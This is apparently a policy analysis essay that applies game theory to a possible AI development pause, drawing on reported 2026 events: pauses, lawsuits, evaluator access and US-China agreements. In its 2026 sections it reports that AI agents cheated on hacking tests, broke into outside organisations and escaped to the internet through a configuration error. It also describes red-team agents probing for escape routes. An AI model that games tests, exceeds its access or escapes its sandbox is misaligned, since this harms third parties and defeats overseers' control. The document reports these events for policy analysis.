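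However, a profitable pause is also more stable, so Doctorow's argument is a reason to oppose a pause but not to expect it to collapse. At a disaster cost of 2, any extra profit worth more than 0.1 to each company would raise R above T.

The profit may also be smaller than he suggests. Stopping training would save the companies money, but they would still compete on price. Without new releases, they would find it harder to stand out, and customers who can switch easily would choose the cheapest of several similar models. To keep prices high, the companies would have to fix prices or shut out cheaper rivals. A law could permit an agreement about training and still prohibit both.

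The effect on smaller companies depends on how the pause works. Bellamy fears that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins will dominate the market. This is likely if everyone must stop where they are. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling on capability, his institute could keep working until it caught up with the leading companies, in about six months at its present speed. The AI Futures Project's plan also aims to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). That would make the plan less attractive to the leading companies.

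A company can profit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed. What it does before the rule takes effect is better evidence of its motives than what it argues. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A company interested only in a cartel would have little reason to slow down before its rivals had agreed to, though six weeks is short enough that a company might accept the delay just to look sincere.

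### The competition-law problem

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which owns the Grok models. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, mostly through public statements on 12 September, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

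The plaintiffs don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead lawyer said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. They object only to a private promise between rivals. They accept that each company may slow down alone, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

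Such a promise could be enough for a pause in a stag hunt, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle if the companies are telling the truth about wanting to stop together.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

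Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests a consortium with limited exemptions from antitrust law. Its members could share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. The government would have to approve it, which would address some of the plaintiffs' concern about private control. The consortium would not bind Chinese developers, but Hammond thinks American companies have to solve the problem among themselves first.

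### What would delay cost?

A pause would also delay any benefits from the next models. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarizes a keynote in which the economist Tyler Cowen calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis and expects it to raise economic growth from about 2% to 2.5% a year. *The Future Cannot Be Paused* recounts the investor Ben Horowitz's argument that AI can't be paused. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he also defends open models as critical for security, innovation and competition, so he would presumably see any restriction on them as a further drawback.

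On Cowen's growth figures, delaying the effect of AI by a year would leave the economy about 0.5% smaller in every later year. Assuming the only alternative is a disaster that destroys the whole economy, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than about half a percentage point. A fiscal crisis or faster growth would increase the loss from delay. If AI raised growth to 20% a year, a one-year delay would reduce later output by about 15%.

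Cowen's view that AI will spread slowly makes a pause seem unnecessary, but it also implies that a pause would do little economic harm. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he argues that inefficient parts of the economy, including much of government, won't adopt AI quickly. If so, many of them will not have absorbed today's models by the time a pause ends. Sloan credits a related point to Jack Clark of Anthropic, that businesses and researchers could spend decades learning to use the models that already exist. Yglesias (2026) adds in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the resources now going into AI would be put to other uses without it.

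Cowen also doubts that Amodei's proposal is a real slowdown. Domani's *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c'è la sfida* quotes him as calling it a momentary, apparent pause before an acceleration, and notes that he sits on Anthropic's council of economic advisers. If he is right, a pause would involve little sacrifice but might also achieve little, depending on what researchers learned during it.

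Delay can make a pause unstable even when the developers would still prefer it to a race. In the worked example with a disaster cost of 4, the payoff is 0.60 from a joint pause (R), 0.50 from racing while the other pauses (T) and −0.09 from a joint race (P). If delay lowers R by more than 0.1, R falls below T and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The developers would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race until delay lowered R by 0.69. Higher profits from a pause would raise R, so Doctorow's and Cowen's objections partly offset each other.

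### Can these models prove anything?

Critics say that a model with enough adjustable numbers can support any conclusion. The worked example supports them, since changing the costs and chances of disaster put the same two developers in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, chicken and a game in which both simply pause. Katzke and Futerman chose payoffs that make the race a stag hunt, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose payoffs that make it a prisoner's dilemma, but neither pair measured the payoffs.

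Models that support a pause are open to this criticism. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe, and Gan assumes a rate of progress in safety research.

Arguments for racing are no better supported. Tan's conclusion that the size of a disaster makes no difference depends on his assumption that a second racer adds no risk. People who argue without equations also rely on unstated numbers. Someone who says that China will never pause, for example, assumes that the probability of Chinese cooperation is zero.

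Defenders reply that the models help identify which disagreements matter. In the worked example, a developer breaks a joint pause if it rates the harm from a disaster below a threshold. The table shows how that threshold changes with the chance that a lone racer causes a disaster.

| Chance of disaster from racing alone | Developer races if it puts the cost of disaster below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 39 |
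| 5% | 7 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 1 |

Disagreement about how much a developer minds losing has a smaller effect. If the chance of disaster stays at 10%, raising the value of a rival's safe win from 0 to 0.4 lowers the threshold only from 4 to 2. Two people who disagree about whether a pause could hold should therefore probably start by discussing how dangerous racing would be. This fits Mowshowitz's view that sincere disputes about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will improve and what it will be able to do.

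Some conclusions hold whatever the numbers are, such as that raising R or lowering T never makes a joint pause harder to sustain. But determining which game the real players are in requires evidence about the numbers. Some of that evidence would be cheap to collect. For example, a survey could ask AI researchers to estimate the chance of disaster twice, once assuming a race and once assuming a coordinated slowdown.

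## What did developers and governments do in 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work without waiting for their rivals. Nobody pauses alone in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so this could be evidence that the AI race is a different game, depending on what they stopped, for how long and why. The table lists the conduct we should expect in each game and the conduct that would be hard to explain.

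| Game | Expected conduct | Conduct that would be hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| One-off prisoner's dilemma | Developers may praise a joint pause, but none gives up ground to a rival | A developer makes a long, costly pause while its rivals race |
| Stag hunt | Developers hold back if they are confident that their rivals will too | A developer races although it knows its rivals have stopped |
| Dollar auction | Whoever is behind keeps raising until its money or resolve runs out | A developer that is behind, and can still pay, quits without a deal |

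### The first pauses

In February, Anthropic dropped a unilateral pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with this policy prefers racing to pausing when a close rival races (P > S), as players do in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. We can't tell from the policy what Anthropic would do if the rival stopped.

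The July petition, "Pacing the Frontier", didn't commit any company to slow down either, since its signatories were employees.

The first pauses followed security failures. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during similar tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

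Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5.1 model on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, two days later, according to 9to5Mac and AFP.

### Amodei's offer and the replies

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting embedded evaluators.

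A developer in a stag hunt might well begin this way, by letting evaluators check its conduct and making a real slowdown depend on how other developers behave. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could have made the same offer, because it loses little ground in the race by letting evaluators in.

The other companies' leaders gave different kinds of support:

- Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.
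- Hassabis expressed support, as Alberto notes.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
- Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported.

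Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. Musk's version, which would hold back releases while research continues, could make a joint slowdown harder because rivals would take longer to see new capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a long lag of this kind can undo pacing.

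### OpenAI's 11 days

In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the several previously unknown faults they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training from then on.

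On 28 September, during the pause, news broke that OpenAI had also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI used this pause to fix a list of faults and resumed once it had fixed them, without asking its rivals to do anything. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more than the pause did, because it lost the income from a finished model, but it could still learn from that model while training the next one.

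### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then with its progress on safety and security. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

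Anthropic used the delay partly to move technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens had already switched and more than 100 others were following. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

The table compares these pauses.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | What it still did |
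|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Used AI agents to test its security |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Resumed training on 1 October |
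| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Continued other research |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Continued other research |

None of these was a full pause, because neither company stopped trying to advance frontier capabilities. Anthropic's training delay came closest. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would erase almost half its lead.

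Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. In his essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, Anthropic's models will need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Even these totals are upper limits on the delay, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

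### Did rivals take advantage?

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents.

Google probably didn't know about Anthropic's training delay when it released these models, because Anthropic didn't announce the delay until 30 November. The models also took far longer to develop than the few weeks in question, so their release isn't good evidence that Google raced while Anthropic paused. In January, Hassabis had said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. That hasn't happened yet, so Google's releases don't contradict his statement.

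OpenAI's September pause was public, so rivals had more warning of it, but 11 days is too short to plan a training run around.

### Did the evaluators start work?

The pledge to admit evaluators, which Altman matched on the day Amodei made it, is the clearest case of one company copying another. Amodei calls this kind of copying a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in adopting the same practices.

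Keeping the pledge took longer. Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The six team members have desks and company equipment, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture and pays for its work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

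OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but argues that the agreements give them less access than Altman promised. In October, OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

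Mowshowitz thinks neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because each has intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off between openness and protecting secrets in arms control. The evaluators can tell the public something about how safely these companies work, but companies can't yet rely on them to reveal that a competitor has secretly sped up.

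### What governments agreed

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei proposed one. On 29 September, he and the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". The accord reaffirms Altman's promise but adds no penalty for breaking it.

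A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

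Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) added that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He stressed that the agreement was unrelated to competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*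 (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but without details it is hard to tell whether this went beyond what Bessent described.

None of these measures requires either country to slow down. An incident channel could still make a future pause more stable, because it would give each side a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for cheating. Sharing test methods could help the two governments agree on how large the danger is. Both measures would matter more in a stag hunt than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

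Trump's statements suggest a third possibility. In Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A player in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome rules that bound both sides, because it prefers a joint pause to a joint race. If Trump would reject even rules that China obeyed, his payoffs are those of Deadlock, in which a player prefers the joint race. But he may just doubt that China would obey them, and Xi gave up nothing by calling for coordination.

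### Why did developers pause alone?

A short pause can make sense even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier worked example with a disaster cost of 2, where a safe win is worth 1, a developer that pauses throughout the race while its rival continues gets −0.02 instead of 0.21, a loss of 0.23. If the race lasts two years and the loss is proportional to the length of the pause, the developer loses about 0.003 from an 11-day pause and about 0.013 from a six-week pause. It would accept either if the pause avoided a slightly larger loss of its own, such as another break-in. In a close race, a six-week pause could reduce its payoff by much more, because it might decide who wins.

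There are at least four explanations for the pauses, and each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Concern about disaster | Pauses without an incident, which last until the models are safer |
| The company's own losses from incidents | Pauses that follow a break-in and end once the company has fixed the fault |
| Legal exposure | Pauses that follow an investigation or lawsuit and cover the conduct in question |
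| A planned share sale | Announcements before the sale, and less restraint after it |

OpenAI's pauses fit the second explanation best. Its September pause began with a security failure and ended with repairs, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But Google didn't stop after similar incidents. It disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies, and then released its four new models. OpenAI may have responded differently because its incidents were more serious or because its leaders were more worried.

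Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of concern about disaster, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. But it also had commercial benefits. Some of the work done during the delay went into protecting the company's models and research secrets from theft, which a developer that cared only about winning would also want.

Legal exposure is harder to assess. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into the industry, which gives companies under investigation a reason to look careful. Antitrust law also discourages companies from agreeing to slow down together, so the absence of a joint pause in 2026 is only weak evidence that developers would have refused one.

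The timing of Anthropic's share sale is ambiguous. Alberto mentions the suspicion that the September essay was marketing for the sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later, which was too late to attract buyers, but it may have waited to avoid scaring them away. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss, although other news may have moved the price.

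Amodei called these "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. We could judge the cost better if Anthropic published how much revenue it expected from the models it held back. It would also help to know whether the company planned the delay before it filed to sell shares, and whether its safety staff or its lawyers proposed it.

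### Why one year can't identify the game

Developers' behavior in 2026 does not show whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The two games differ in what a developer does once it is confident that its rivals have stopped, and no developer faced that choice in 2026. Their rivals were still racing, and in both games the best reply to racing is to race.

The year's events are weak evidence of whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose we start by thinking the two games equally likely. If a developer in either game has an 80% chance of pausing for 11 days after a break-in, such a pause leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a developer has a 90% chance of publicly supporting a slowdown in a stag hunt and an 80% chance in a prisoner's dilemma, a statement of support raises the probability of a stag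 hunt only from 50% to 53%. It would be stronger evidence if one developer stopped for a year and a rival verified this and stopped too. If the chance of that is 60% in a stag hunt and 5% in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the probability of a stag hunt would rise from 50% to 92%.

Even then, the game might be a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the rival stops because it fears a renewed race. To rule this out, we would have to see whether the rival kept to the pause when it could cheat without being caught.

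The dollar auction is no easier to test. Spending rose throughout the year and no leading developer quit, as we should expect if each is trying to outlast the others, but growing demand for AI would also lead companies to build more data centres. Anthropic delayed a training run for six weeks while it still had plenty of money, but it stayed in the race, so the delay is consistent with a dollar auction. The clearest test would be a developer that fell behind, had no prospect of profit from its next model and could still raise money. If it kept spending, the dollar auction would explain its conduct better than demand would.

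The players may not all be in the same game, and their payoffs can change. In February, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, and in November it delayed a training run. Between those decisions, the break-ins occurred, and Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue and sold shares. Any of these events could have changed what it stood to gain by racing.

Anthropic's decision in January should be more informative than its first delay. If it extends the delay after finishing its security repairs, protecting its own secrets will be a less convincing explanation for it. Its rivals now know about the delay, so they can choose to slow down in response or use the extra weeks to catch up.
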